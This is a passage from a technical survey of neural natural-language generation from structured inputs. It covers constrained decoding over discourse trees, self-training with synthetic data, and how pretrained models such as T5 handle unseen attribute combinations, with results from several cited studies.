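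Free ordering causes ambiguity when two acts have the same label. If the network opens an INFORM inside a CONTRAST, the program may be unable to determine which of the two INFORM nodes it corresponds to. The program tracks each possibility and discards those that later brackets rule out. It blocks a token only when no possibility is left.

Blocking a candidate means setting its score to zero during beam search, which frees its place for another. A reranker can choose only among the texts the search has finished. Balakrishnan and colleagues tried reranking and constrained decoding on the same network. Reranking raised tree accuracy from 94.86% to 97.6% on E2E and from 92.5% to 95.4% on Weather, while constrained decoding raised it to 99.25% and 96.92%, respectively.

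### Human judgements of the four generators

Tree accuracy is a biased measure of this method because the program enforces the property that tree accuracy measures, so the human judgements are better evidence. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared four versions of the network: one with flat inputs, one with added tokens for the number of contrasts, joins and sentences, one with trees, and one with trees and constrained decoding. Annotators marked each output as correct or incorrect. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on the full test sets and on subsets meant to be harder.

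| Generator | E2E, all | E2E, hard | Weather, all | Weather, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat input | 63.85 | 30.87 | 77.09 | 79.04 |
| Flat input with tokens | 69.02 | 42.29 | 81.56 | 83.93 |
| Tree | 83.85 | 54.35 | 87.61 | 85.97 |
| Tree with constrained decoding | 85.89 | 66.09 | 91.82 | 93.44 |

The hard E2E subset consists of 230 examples whose human text contains "but". Much of the gap between 30.87% and 66.09% comes from the input rather than skill. Annotators compared each output with the human text and counted a missing contrast as an error, even though the flat input did not specify one. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they share the same network and input. Between them, constrained decoding added about 12 points on the hard E2E subset and 7 on the hard Weather subset.

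For the hard Weather subset, the researchers chose 400 test inputs with at least one CONTRAST or JUSTIFY, plus the 313 test inputs with combinations of argument types that never occur in training. These 313 are unseen combinations in the strict sense, but the published score pools them with the other 400, so their own error rate is unknown. The subset as a whole was not clearly harder, since three of the four generators did better on it than on the full test set. One of the three was the flat generator, which the researchers had expected to struggle most.

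*A Tree-to-Sequence Model for Neural NLG in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Rao, Upasani and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by much of the same team, shows the effect of discourse relations more clearly by reporting tree accuracy separately for Weather inputs with and without them. The ordinary tree generator scored 96.62% on inputs without relations but only 83.30% on those with them. Constrained decoding raised the second figure to 91.61%. All the generators were close to 100% on trees with up to three dialogue acts, and the differences appeared in larger trees. Trees with seven or more acts were the least common, at under 0.5% of the training set.

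In one of their E2E examples, a common pattern seems to override the input. The MR contrasts a restaurant's two drawbacks, its rating of 1 out of 5 and its unsuitability for children, with its Italian food. The ordinary generator left out the Italian food and wrote that the place is not child-friendly "but it has a customer rating of 1 out of 5", which contrasts one drawback with the other. Rao and colleagues attribute such errors to the many training texts that contrast ratings with family-friendliness. With constrained decoding, their own generator put the "but" in the right place.

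They also point out that constrained decoding does not change what the network learns. It removes bad candidates, so it helps only if the network already gives a good one a reasonable probability. (Later researchers avoided this limitation by using the method to filter synthetic training texts.) Rao and colleagues also changed the network, using an encoder that computes each node's state from its children's states instead of reading the tree as a plain string. On Weather inputs with discourse relations, this encoder raised tree accuracy from 83.30% to 88.80% without constraints, and adding constraints raised it to 94.13%.

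### Carrying relations from weather to restaurants

Another experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues comes closer to a direct test of compositional generalization. They divided E2E into 26,896 examples without discourse relations and 24,530 with them. They trained one tree generator on the E2E examples without relations, and another on the same examples plus the full Weather training set. Neither used constrained decoding. The test set contained only restaurant inputs with relations.

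Neither generator produced a single valid output. This is unsurprising for the first, whose training data contained no discourse relations. The second had learned relations from weather reports and restaurant attributes from E2E, so the main novelty was their combination. Its failure suggests that it had learned relations as part of weather reports rather than as something that applies to any pair of facts. No restaurant example in its training data contained a relation, so training did little to encourage the more general pattern.

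Knowledge of relations transferred from the weather data to E2E only once training included some E2E examples with relations. When the researchers added 5% of these examples, or about 1,200, the generator trained only on E2E reached a tree accuracy of 53.72%, while the one also trained on weather data reached 76%.

### Errors that pass the check

Constrained decoding found no valid output for about 1.5% of the Weather test inputs (roughly 47 of 3,121). In most of these cases, the network repeated itself, as in "will be be be". Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the constraints left it stuck in a state resembling the end of a text. They excluded these inputs from the scores of all four generators. Counting them as errors would lower the constrained generator's human-judged correctness from 91.82% to about 90.4%, still above the 87.61% for the tree generator without constraints.

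A more serious limit is that constrained decoding, like tree accuracy, does not check the words. If the input for Parker contains only the absence of snow, the network cannot open a bracket for cloud cover, but it can still write "and it will be sunny" as plain words inside the INFORM act. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the network sometimes stated unsupported facts outside the annotation, especially when the input was unusual, which is when protection is most needed.

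They tried to catch such additions with a second neural model that labels the attributes mentioned in the finished text. Discarding the outputs it flagged raised correctness among the rest from 85.89% to 87.44% on E2E and from 91.82% to 93.84% on Weather. However, a system that discards outputs needs a way to replace them.

Facebook's deployed dialogue systems used templates for that purpose. According to Arun, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG*, these systems compared the brackets in each finished output with those in the input and switched to a template if the two differed. In the team's experience, outputs that failed the comparison were always wrong, but some that passed were unacceptable too. For example, replies about the time could have the wrong tense, and replies about reminders could have a faulty order. When the team went further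 down the list of candidates to find one with matching brackets, its words were often incorrect. Constrained decoding also searches for matching brackets, so it may have the same problem.

Generators with a written grammar can rule out hallucination because every phrase comes from a rule tied to some part of the input. The program also tracks which parts the text has covered, an idea that Balakrishnan and colleagues borrowed. Their method uses training texts with labelled phrases instead of a grammar, but it has no rule that ties each word to a fact.

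In *Neural NLG for Methodius*, Stevens-Guille, Maskharashvili and colleagues (2020) measured what happens when a neural network replaces such a grammar. Methodius is a rule-based system that describes museum exhibits and compares them with ones the visitor has already seen, using "like" for similarities and "unlike" for contrasts. The researchers trained LSTM networks on about 4,300 of its texts, with and without discourse relations in the input. The facts alone determine the right word, since two exhibits either share a property or do not, but the networks without relations sometimes confused "like" and "unlike". One output used "unlike" to compare a marriage cauldron with other exhibits, then described them all as being in the same museum. With relations in the input, the basic network made 12 errors in these comparisons on 799 test inputs, none of which swapped "like" and "unlike".

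Even the best networks omitted, repeated or invented some content. Careless crowd workers cannot have caused these errors, because the texts in this experiment came from fixed rules.

Relations in the input seem to matter most when training examples are scarce. In *Neural Methodius Revisited*, Maskharashvili, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a large version of the pretrained model T5 and rewrote the inputs as simple sentences. With 1% to 5% of the training data, or about 40 to 210 examples, including the relations significantly reduced errors on every measure. With half of the data, the difference was no longer significant.

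## Synthetic data and self-training, 2018 to 2022

A program can recombine attributes into as many new inputs as researchers want, but people have to write the texts that go with them. Self-training uses the generator itself to write the missing texts. It starts from some human-written pairs and a large supply of inputs without texts:

1. Train a generator on the human-written pairs.
2. Use it to write texts for the other inputs.
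3. Keep all of the resulting synthetic pairs, or only those that pass a check.
4. Train a new generator on the synthetic and the human-written pairs, either together or one after the other.
5. Return to step 2 with the new generator, and stop when the results no longer improve.

The main danger is that the generator learns to repeat its own errors. If it tends to omit the price when the input also contains a rating, step 2 produces thousands of texts without a price, and step 4 trains the new generator to omit it too.

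Errors do not always build up in this way. He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, trained a network on 100,000 English–German sentence pairs, used it to translate millions of other English sentences, and kept every translation. One round raised BLEU from 15.6 to 17.9. This is odd at first sight, because a network should have nothing to learn from its own output. If the new network p starts with the weights of the old network p*, and the synthetic texts are random samples from p*, the training signal cancels out:

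```
average of ∇ log p(Y | X) over texts Y drawn from p*  =  0     when p = p*
```

Yet a network that started from the old weights still reached 17.5. Most of the gain came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Without dropout during training on the synthetic pairs, the score was only 16.3. Dropout forces the network to produce the same text from slightly different internal states, and He and colleagues argue that this makes its outputs for similar inputs more alike. A wrong output can then improve if the outputs for similar inputs are right. But in a small experiment on adding two numbers, some predictions got worse because the predictions for similar inputs were wrong.

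An unseen combination may have few correct neighbours. In the 2018 experiment by Reed, Oraby and Walker, the network failed on every restaurant with both a high price and a high rating, so unchecked self-training would have had only faulty texts for that pair. Du, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Self-training with Two-phase Self-augmentation for Few-shot Dialogue Generation*, measured the damage in seven dialogue domains with about 50 human-written examples each. Training on all synthetic texts increased the number of missing or redundant attribute values in five domains. For restaurants, it rose from 1.95 to 6.51 per 100 values. Their own method chose its inputs more carefully and used a rule-based check to discard texts with the wrong values. Removing only this check raised the error rate in six domains, for example from 2.04 to 5.85 for laptops. (In the seventh, taxis, there were no errors either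 way.)

Researchers can make sure that a synthetic text matches its input either by starting with the text and working out which input it expresses, or by starting with the input and accepting only a text that expresses it.

### Working out the input from the text

The first approach is easiest when a program can compute the input from any sentence. Elder and Hokamp (2018) used it in *Generating High-Quality Surface Realizations Using Data Augmentation and Factored Sequence Models*, where the generator receives the words of a sentence in random order and in dictionary form, with grammatical labels, and has to restore the sentence. They took sentences from Wikipedia, labelled them with an automatic parser and shuffled the words. Adding 642,960 such examples to the 12,375 official ones raised BLEU from 43.11 to 68.86. Because each input is computed from its text, the two match except where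 the parser makes errors. But the task tests grammar and word order, since the input already contains nearly every word of the text. For data-to-text generation, the parser has to recover facts from the text.

Kedzie and McKeown (2019), in *A Good Sample is Hard to Find*, built such a parser for E2E. They also had to get unusual texts out of a generator that preferred common ones. In the training data, "near Burger King" occurs only in inputs with all eight attributes. When they asked for it in an input with three, the name did not appear in any of the 512 candidates of a very wide beam search. They therefore added random noise to the decoder's state h at each position i:

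```
h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + εᵢ,     where the variance of εᵢ is σ² / i
```

The noise is strongest at the first words, where it pushes the text in a new direction, and then fades so the sentence can finish fluently. This method produced more than 10,000 new texts containing "Burger King".

Noise of this kind damages the content more often than the grammar. For an Italian restaurant with a high rating, one sample was "The Cambridge Blue is a restaurant located near the Bakers", which omits the food and the rating and invents a location. But the parser extracts a name, a type and a nearby place from this sentence, and pairing it with those three attributes makes a good training example. Sampling each word from the network's probabilities also produces varied texts, but these were more often ungrammatical, and changing the input cannot fix the grammar.

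For each input size, Kedzie and McKeown drew 25,000 random inputs, favouring rare values. They generated 200 noisy texts per input, kept the 20 most probable, removed duplicates, and parsed the rest. This produced 501,909 synthetic pairs, about twelve times the size of the E2E training set. One round of self-training reduced a plain encoder-decoder's errors in attribute values on the test set from 115 to zero. The best neural system in the E2E competition had made 67.

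The same hand-written rules that parsed the training texts also counted these errors, so an error that the rules miss could go unnoticed in both the training texts and the count. It is reassuring, though, that two students who compared 100 outputs with those of the competition system never judged the self-trained generator less correct.

The choice of parser affected how many errors remained. When Kedzie and McKeown replaced the rules with trained classifiers, 19 errors remained, even though the two parsers were about equally accurate on validation data. They had designed the rules to reject doubtful texts, which loses little when the generator can produce hundreds of thousands more. The classifiers had also learned from E2E's pairs, so they may have picked up some of their noise.

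Self-training had two other drawbacks. The self-trained generator wrote 2.3 sentences per text, against 1.8 in the human references, because it often added safe content such as a separate sentence about families. When the researchers kept restaurant names in the text instead of using placeholders, self-training removed all 286 errors in names and nearby places but increased food-type errors from 14 to 125. They described training in this setting as less stable and did not find the cause.

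These results come from the standard E2E test set, where few sets of attributes are likely to be new. They show that synthetic data can make a generator more reliable on fairly familiar inputs. Combinations with no human-written examples are a harder test.

### Combining two datasets by relabelling

Reed, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Mistakes*, set up that test with two restaurant datasets, E2E and one on New York restaurants. Both contain names, cuisines, locations and prices. E2E alone also has customer ratings, types such as "pub", nearby places and family-friendliness, while only the New York data has explicit recommendations and the quality of the food, service and decor. The researchers trained an LSTM encoder-decoder on 76,832 texts, half from each dataset. They then wrote 3,040 test inputs with three to ten attributes each, including at least one exclusive to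 each dataset. The training texts covered every attribute, but none combined attributes exclusive to E2E with those exclusive to the New York data.

On inputs that combined E2E and New York attributes, the network made 45 errors per 100 attributes, and only 3.5% of its outputs were free of errors. It made 18 errors per 100 attributes on ordinary E2E inputs and six on ordinary New York inputs, so most of the failure came from combining the two. Marking each attribute with its source raised the share of error-free outputs to only 5.5%.

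Many of the faulty outputs did mix the two sources, however. One test input asked for a cheap fast-food pub with fantastic food and good decor that is not family-friendly. Without the location, which the text got right, the example looks like this:

```
requested    cuisine = fast food;  eatType = pub;  price = cheap;
             food quality = fantastic;  decor = good;  familyFriendly = no

text         NAME is a fast food restaurant … it has good food
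             and it is not family friendly.

relabelled   cuisine = fast food;  food quality = good;  familyFriendly = no
```

The text omits the price, the decor and the word "pub", and it changes "fantastic" to "good". Training on this pair unchanged would teach the network all four errors. Reed and colleagues instead used a rule-based program to extract the attributes from the text and use them as the new input. The resulting pair is correct, and it combines food quality, which appears only in the New York data, with family-friendliness, which appears only in E2E, so no human-written example contains both.

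Relabelling works because an error in a training pair is a mismatch between the input and the text, so changing either one can remove it. Changing the input is far easier because it only requires recognizing phrases such as "good food", whereas correcting the text would require a generator that can already handle the combination. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser had corrected E2E's inputs in the same way, but their aim was to clean existing examples in which people had written the faulty texts. Here the generator's faulty texts supply combinations that the human texts lack.

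Some incorrect outputs can't be relabelled because they have no valid input. One example is an output that states three times that a restaurant is in midtown, since an input lists each attribute only once. Another is an output containing "friendly food", since "friendly" is not a possible value for food. From the 3,040 outputs of one network, the researchers obtained 1,405 usable pairs that mixed the sources. They added these to the training data, retrained, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

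Because the test inputs had been used in training, the researchers wrote another 3,040. The best network produced perfect outputs for 5.3% of these before self-training and 80.7% afterwards, and its errors per 100 attributes fell from 45 to 3. Even for the longest inputs, more than half of the outputs were perfect. When they added each synthetic pair only once instead of keeping repeats, the share of perfect outputs was 50.7%.

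Like Kedzie and McKeown, Reed and colleagues used one set of rules for both relabelling and scoring, but they also checked the rules by hand. On 200 outputs of the original networks, the average error rate per 100 attributes was 46 when two experts did the scoring and 45 when the program did. On pairs used for self-training, the correlation between human and automatic error rates was 0.95.

By the final test, the network's training data contained many synthetic texts that mixed the two sources, so the gain does not mean that it learned to combine attributes from any two datasets. The method works by adding unseen combinations to the training data, which requires a generator that sometimes produces them by accident. Reed and colleagues warn that this may not happen with more distant domains, such as restaurants and hotels, and suggest starting with a few human-written examples in that case.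 Consistent with this warning, Balakrishnan and colleagues' attempt to transfer discourse relations from weather reports to restaurants produced no valid output until training included some restaurant examples with relations.

### Mining texts from Reddit

A generator can't supply wording it has never learned, so *AUGNLG* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) searched about 700 million Reddit utterances for extra training texts in domains with only about 50 human-written examples. It first collected typical phrases from those examples, such as "with kids" for restaurants, and retrieved every utterance that contained one. A classifier then removed utterances from other domains, such as a question about films for children. Finally, a parser trained on the same 50 or so examples labelled the attributes in each remaining text. This gave an average of 34,000 pairs of attributes and text per domain.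 The generator, the pretrained language model GPT-2, was trained on these pairs and then on the human-written examples.

Across seven domains, GPT-2 trained only on the human-written examples made between 9 and 29 errors per 100 attribute values. Adding the Reddit pairs reduced this to between 5 and 14. The method also reduced errors in all seven domains for SC-GPT, a stronger baseline built by training GPT-2 on other dialogue datasets.

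The parser is the weak point because it got many of the labels wrong. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.77 on these domains and 0.68 on a second collection of 16. In four of those 16 domains, Xu and colleagues retrained the parser on up to 1,500 examples. Its F1 rose to about 0.95, and the generator's BLEU score rose too. But 1,500 examples are also enough to train the generator directly. For bus travel, the Reddit pairs raised BLEU from 7.9 to 14.4 with 50 human-written examples and made almost no difference with 1,500. For flights, adding the pairs to 1,500 examples lowered BLEU from 29.2 to 26.6.

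When Du and colleagues reran the comparison with SC-GPT using the published code and data, AUGNLG made more errors than SC-GPT alone in six of the seven domains and tied in the other. In restaurants, AUGNLG made 2.28 errors per 100 values and SC-GPT made 1.95, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported 2.99 for AUGNLG and 6.89 for SC-GPT. The two evaluations differ in several ways. Du and colleagues generated five texts per input and scored the one with the fewest errors, and their SC-GPT seems to have learned from a larger set of dialogue data. If so, it was better trained to begin with and had less to gain from noisy Reddit pairs. They did not repeat the comparison with plain GPT-2, so AUGNLG's improvement over that model is less in doubt.

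### Checking the text against the input

The second approach leaves the input unchanged. It suits tree-shaped inputs because a program can compare the brackets in a text with those in its input. Arun and colleagues used this check to reduce the number of texts that people had to write, and Facebook also used it to catch errors in its deployed dialogue systems.

The researchers first grouped their training examples so that all examples in a group needed the same wording apart from interchangeable values. The 7,163 examples about alarms fell into 188 groups, and the 9,716 about reminders into 739. They kept one human-written text from each group, but sampled more sparsely for weather, which had 15,456 groups. They then trained BART, a pretrained language model, on these texts, using a program that kept swapping in new times, dates and tasks. BART wrote candidate texts for unlabelled inputs,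 and the researchers kept the first candidate whose brackets matched the input. Since BART was too slow for their dialogue systems, they used its texts to train an LSTM of about two megabytes, then trained the LSTM further on the human-written texts.

The table gives the small network's tree accuracy. The first two results use the same human-written examples and swapping of values.

| Domain | Share of human-written data kept | Without synthetic texts | With synthetic texts | Trained on all human-written data |
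|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2.6% | 83.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Time | 6.0% | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reminder | 7.5% | 96.3 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| Weather | 7.5% | 77.8 | 89.8 | 91.4 |

The table shows the best of five training runs, which favors the networks trained without synthetic texts because their results varied widely from run to run. For alarms, their standard deviation was 20.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the networks trained with synthetic texts. A typical gain from synthetic texts would therefore be larger than the table shows.

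The last round of training was meant to correct BART's errors. Arun and colleagues warn that if BART gets one input wrong, it will repeat the error on all similar inputs, and a single correct human text may not outweigh the repeated errors. Checking for matching brackets does not catch every such error, as they had found with wrong tenses. On 150 difficult inputs about time, the last round raised the share of acceptable outputs from 96.0% to 98.6%.

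Discarding texts with the wrong brackets means that a difficult input adds nothing to the training data if BART never generates a valid text for it. Constrained decoding nearly always produces a valid text, but it is slow. In *Self-Training for Compositional Neural NLG in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Li, Stevens-Guille and colleagues (2021) measured 925 replies per second for ordinary decoding with an LSTM and 13 with constraints. At about 80 milliseconds per reply, constrained decoding is too slow for some dialogue systems, so Li and colleagues used it only to generate synthetic training texts, where speed matters less, and used ordinary decoding for the final replies.

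Their version also prevented the network from putting, say, the placeholder for a city inside the bracket for a day. This error is rare with plenty of training data but common with little. For inputs, they deleted parts of existing trees in every permissible way, which gave 137,000 new trees for the Weather data. After three rounds of self-training, tree accuracy with ordinary decoding was as follows:

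| Network | All 25,390 human texts, no self-training | All human texts, with self-training | 253 human texts, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, not pretrained | 94.2 | 96.6 | about 90 |
| BART, pretrained | 98.0 | 99.3 | about 97 |

The self-trained LSTM needed 5,078 human texts, a fifth of the total, to match ordinary training on all the data. BART needed 507, or 2%, and the remaining difference in tree accuracy was not statistically significant. Overall, Li and colleagues reported that self-training reduced the data needed by a factor of five to ten for the LSTM and fifty for BART. Human judges found 4.8% of BART's replies ungrammatical when it was trained on 2% of the data and 3.0% when it was trained on all of it, which was also not a significant difference.

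Self-training without constraints also helped, but less. The gain from another method, which needs no brackets, fell between the two. This method trains a second network to recover the input from the text, then ranks candidate texts by how easily the input can be recovered from them. The second network does a similar job to Kedzie and McKeown's parser, but it ranks texts for a fixed input instead of assigning a new input to each text.

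Here too, constraints on brackets do not check the words. One reply from the BART version trained on 2% of the data included the claim that the temperature "will drop", although the input contained only a temperature and the fact that it would not be warm. If a synthetic text contains such an addition, the next generator learns from it.

### Unseen combinations and small training sets

Most of these experiments used small training sets, which usually lack many combinations and also contain fewer examples of every phrase. A better score could therefore mean that the synthetic texts solved either problem, or both. The table separates the two as far as the published results allow.

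| Study | How text and input come to match | Did it test unseen combinations? |
|---|---|---|
| Kedzie and McKeown | rules or classifiers derive the input from the text | hardly; standard test sets |
| Reed and colleagues | rules derive the input from the text | yes; every test input mixed two sources |
| Xu and colleagues | a parser trained on about 50 examples labels found texts | yes in seven domains, but mixed with the effect of small training sets |
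| Du and colleagues | rules reject texts with wrong values | as above |
| Arun and colleagues | brackets in the text must match the input | no in three domains; partly for weather |
| Li and colleagues | constrained decoding enforces matching brackets | partly, without separate scores |

In the seven domains that Xu and colleagues and Du and colleagues used, the test sets contain an average of 473 different inputs once values are removed, and the training sets only 50, so at least 423 of the 473 are unseen combinations. The Reddit pairs supplied some of these, from 21% of the test combinations for laptops to 71% for hotels. In the other 16 domains, training and test sets both average a little over 30 combinations, so most test combinations probably had a human-written example, and the difficulty lay in new wording and values.

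Arun and colleagues kept one example for each group in three domains, which removed repetition but preserved the variety of combinations. Their results for alarms indicate that thousands of human-written texts added almost nothing beyond the first 188, as long as BART could supply enough text. For weather, they left out many groups but did not report how the network performed on them.

Li and colleagues' smallest training set can contain at most 253 of the 4,690 structures that Mehta and colleagues counted in the full Weather data. Some test inputs must therefore have had structures with no human-written example in the training set, which makes 97% impressive. But the new trees came from the existing training inputs, apparently including those whose human texts the researchers had set aside, so the synthetic data may have covered many of the same structures. All the new trees were also smaller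 than the originals, and the experiment did not test trees larger than those in the data.

The methods also differ in the labor and computing time they require. Rules need someone to list the phrases for every attribute, which is manageable for eight restaurant attributes but, as Kedzie and McKeown point out, soon becomes tedious for more complex inputs. Checks on brackets avoid this but need training texts in which annotators have marked every phrase. Constrained decoding adds computing time. At the speed Li and colleagues measured for BART, about two replies per second, one pass over 137,000 inputs takes about 21 hours on a single graphics processor. The Facebook method involves training three models in sequence, and Arun and colleagues thought another 500 to 1,000 human-written examples might bring a simpler method close to the same quality. They considered the extra engineering worthwhile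 for complex domains such as weather, but not for all four domains.

Reed and colleagues' gain remains the clearest evidence that synthetic data can help with unseen combinations, though it comes from flat inputs in a single domain. For tree-shaped inputs, Mehta and colleagues reported a separate score for unseen structures. With 250 human-written examples, self-training raised tree accuracy on these structures from 29.8% to 43.7% when a learned quality score filtered the synthetic texts, but only to 31.4% when every synthetic text was kept.

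## Pretrained models and the gap that size did not close, 2020 to 2022

Several of the generators that wrote synthetic texts, including BART and GPT-2, had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before they received a single input paired with a text. Researchers call this first stage pretraining and the later training on a particular task fine-tuning. T5, the model in most of the experiments below, learned mainly by filling gaps. A program removes stretches of words from a web page, and the network has to restore them, as in this invented example:

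```
input     Blaha, who worked as __(1)__, was born in __(2)__.
target    (1) a fighter pilot    (2) San Antonio
```

T5's pretraining also included translation, summarization and question answering, but no task with structured inputs.

Pretraining might help a network handle combinations that are missing from its fine-tuning data. For example, birthplaces might always occur with birth dates in that data, but on the web they also occur next to occupations, schools and spouses. A pretrained network should therefore already be able to phrase such facts together, so fine-tuning only has to teach it which part of the input each phrase expresses.

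Chen, Eavani and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument in *Few-Shot NLG with Pre-Trained Language Model*. They divided the task into copying the right facts, which a network can learn from a handful of examples, and composing sentences around them, which is much the same in every domain. Their generator combined GPT-2 with a copying mechanism and wrote the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles from the fact boxes beside them. With 200 training examples about people, it reached a BLEU score of 36.1. The same network with random starting weights scored 15.3, below an LSTM with copying (21.3), so the gain came from pretraining and not from the network's design. Content improved along with fluency. Human judges counted 1.12 facts per text that the fact box contradicted or did not contain, against 2.17 for the LSTM, which described an Indonesian footballer as an "international cricketer".

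### Fewer errors, but not equally everywhere

In *Few-shot Natural Language Generation for Task-Oriented Dialog*, Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) scored familiar and new combinations separately, which Chen and colleagues did not do. They did this for restaurants, one of the seven small domains that later self-training studies also used. They fine-tuned each generator on 50 human-written examples and split the 129 test inputs by whether the same dialogue act and attributes occurred together in training. The table gives missing and redundant values per 100 attribute values.

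| Generator | Combination in training | Combination not in training |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Wen and colleagues | 40.82 | 51.98 |
| GPT-2 | 3.26 | 17.36 |
| SC-GPT | 1.09 | 4.96 |

GPT-2 made about a twelfth as many errors as the LSTM on familiar combinations, but a third as many on new ones. The LSTM's gap between the two was small only because it failed on both. SC-GPT, which was also trained on about 400,000 dialogue examples from other domains, made far fewer errors than GPT-2, but still more than four times as many on new combinations as on familiar ones. These figures understate the errors of all three generators, because Peng and colleagues produced five texts per input and scored the one with the fewest errors. In a separate trial with 16 training examples, they added a restaurant's name to a familiar kind of reservation, and GPT-2 wrote that the table was booked "for 10 minutes",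 which was not in the input.

Results on new domains were more encouraging. Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, wrote WebNLG's triples as a plain string and fine-tuned T5 on them without a planning step. The strongest earlier system overall, DualEnc, orders the triples with one network and words them with another. On categories missing from the training data, T5-large scored 52.8 BLEU and DualEnc scored 36.7. Human raters judged 90% of T5's texts on these categories accurate, against 66% of DualEnc's. On familiar categories the two were close, at 92% and 89%. Given the predicate "christening date" for a ship, DualEnc wrote that the ship "was inaugurated", while T5 wrote "was christened". T5 could have learned that verb from web text during pretraining, even if it never appeared in WebNLG's training texts.

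Model size also mattered. The table gives BLEU scores for four versions of T5 with different numbers of parameters, the network's adjustable weights.

| Version | Parameters | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 million | 62.6 | 38.8 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 62.8 | 52.0 |

Kale and Rastogi concluded that model capacity is critical for generalizing beyond the training domains, but the gain from size appears only in the right-hand column, where many predicates are new. The largest model did no better than the smallest on the familiar half of WebNLG, which comes closer to testing new combinations alone. Because BLEU scores can hide omissions, this result is at most a hint that size helps more with unknown words than with unknown combinations.

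The kind of pretraining can matter as much as the amount. Kale and Roy (2020), in *Machine Translation Pre-training for Data-to-Text Generation*, used a Czech restaurant dataset in which no test input shares its combination of dialogue act and attributes with a training input. A network without pretraining left out or garbled at least one value in 63.18% of its texts. Pretraining on filling gaps in English and Czech text reduced this to 24.82%, and pretraining on translation between the two languages reduced it to 1.9%. Translation requires carrying over everything in the input, which may be why it helped so much. However, TGen, an older LSTM system, reached 2.75% by using placeholders and choosing the Czech case endings in a separate step, so the new combinations can't have been the main obstacle. Much of the difficulty probably lay in translating values and inflecting names, such as turning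 "Pivo" into "Pivu".

### Seen and unseen trees

Mehta and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of new combinations, so they made sure that every relation, act and argument name appeared in training at least once. They drew four training sets from the Weather data, each containing the one before it, with 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 structures and one human-written example of each. Trees that differ only in their values count as one structure. The seen test set has 1,121 inputs whose structures all occur in the smallest training set, and the unseen test set has 1,170 inputs whose structures occur in none of the four. They used a second pair of sets, of similar size, for validation.

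On the validation sets, T5-small's tree accuracy was 47% to 80% lower in relative terms on unseen structures than on seen ones, depending on the training set. With 250 training examples, accuracy on unseen structures was 8.77%. If the 80% drop belongs to that training set, accuracy on seen structures was about 44%.

Some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of the unseen structures as well as their novelty. The 250 structures in the smallest training set are only about 5% of the 4,690 in the full training data, but they seem to account for over a third of the original test inputs. They are therefore common, and common structures tend to be small. Mehta and colleagues did not report separate results for unseen structures of the same size as the seen ones.

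They also tested whether a larger model and more data would solve the problem. This time they trained on all 16,816 examples with one of the 1,000 structures, or about 17 per structure. The table gives tree accuracy on the validation sets.

| Model | Seen structures | Unseen structures |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 99.54% | 64.02% |
| T5-base | 99.63% | 55.80% |
| T5-large | 99.36% | 58.45% |

All three models had mastered the task for structures in their training data, so they had learned the bracket format and how to word each argument. But each got more than a third of the unseen trees wrong. T5-small did best on these, although T5-large has about ten times as many parameters.

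The ranking of the three sizes is less certain than the gap. Mehta and colleagues published one figure per model, without the variation between training runs. During training, they kept whichever version of the network had the highest accuracy on seen structures. When that accuracy stays close to 100%, it is a poor guide to which version handles unseen structures best. A different selection rule might have changed the ranking, but it would very likely not have closed a gap of 35 to 44 points.

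These results are consistent with the benefit of size on WebNLG's new categories. A larger T5 has probably learned more about what words like "christening" mean and how people use them, which helps with an unfamiliar predicate. The weather inputs contain only familiar argument names. The difficulty is arranging the arguments under the right acts and relations, inside labelled brackets that web pages do not contain. The two studies also used different metrics. One misplaced fact lowers a text's BLEU score only slightly but makes the text fail on tree accuracy.

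Even T5-3B is far smaller than the leading language models of 2026, and the largest model Mehta and colleagues tested had 800 million parameters. They found that a tenfold increase in size did not help at that scale with that training set. From 2023 onwards, researchers studied whether much larger models fail in the same way.

### Inputs written as sentences

A possible culprit was the input format. T5 had learned from sentences, and then fine-tuning presented it with strings of brackets and labels. Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Template Guided Text Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, called this mismatch representation bias. They proposed turning every unit into a simple sentence before the network receives it:

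```
plain input       inform ( restaurant = Opa! )  inform ( cuisine = greek )
template input    How about the restaurant Opa!. The restaurant serves greek food.
human text        Opa! is a nice greek restaurant. How does it sound?
```

Each kind of unit needs one template, so a typical service needs 15 to 30. The templates can be clumsy, because the network rewrites them as fluent text.

They tested T5-small on a large collection of dialogues with virtual assistants. In domains absent from training, templates raised BLEU from 14.9 to 22.2. Printing the templates unchanged scored 16.1, which also beat T5 with plain inputs. Only 0.7% of texts had a missing value with plain inputs and none did with templates, so there was almost nothing to improve by that measure. But when human raters scored how well the texts conveyed the information in new domains, on a scale from 1 to 3, they gave the plain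 version 2.36 and the template version 2.55. One input named an actor, Antonio Bustorff, under the new attribute "starring". With the plain input, T5 wrote that he had directed the film, an error that a search for his name would not find. With the template "Antonio Bustorff acted in it", it kept the right verb.

Mehta and colleagues extended the idea to trees. In their main example, a user asks, "Is it jacket weather?" and the system plans this reply:

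```
NO
INFORM           condition = light rain;  humidity = extremely humid;
                 date = today;  location = Palo Alto
JUSTIFY
    RECOMMEND    attire_not = jacket;  date = today;  location = Palo Alto
    INFORM       condition_not = cold;  date = today;  location = Palo Alto
```

A program starts at the top of the tree and looks up a template for each node. The template for JUSTIFY puts the recommendation first, then "because", then the reason, and calls on further templates to fill in both parts. With the place and date shortened to dots, the result is:

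```
[NO No]
[INFORM there will be [light rain] [extremely humid] …]
[JUSTIFY [RECOMMEND [jacket] is not recommended …]
         because [INFORM there won't be [cold] …]]
```

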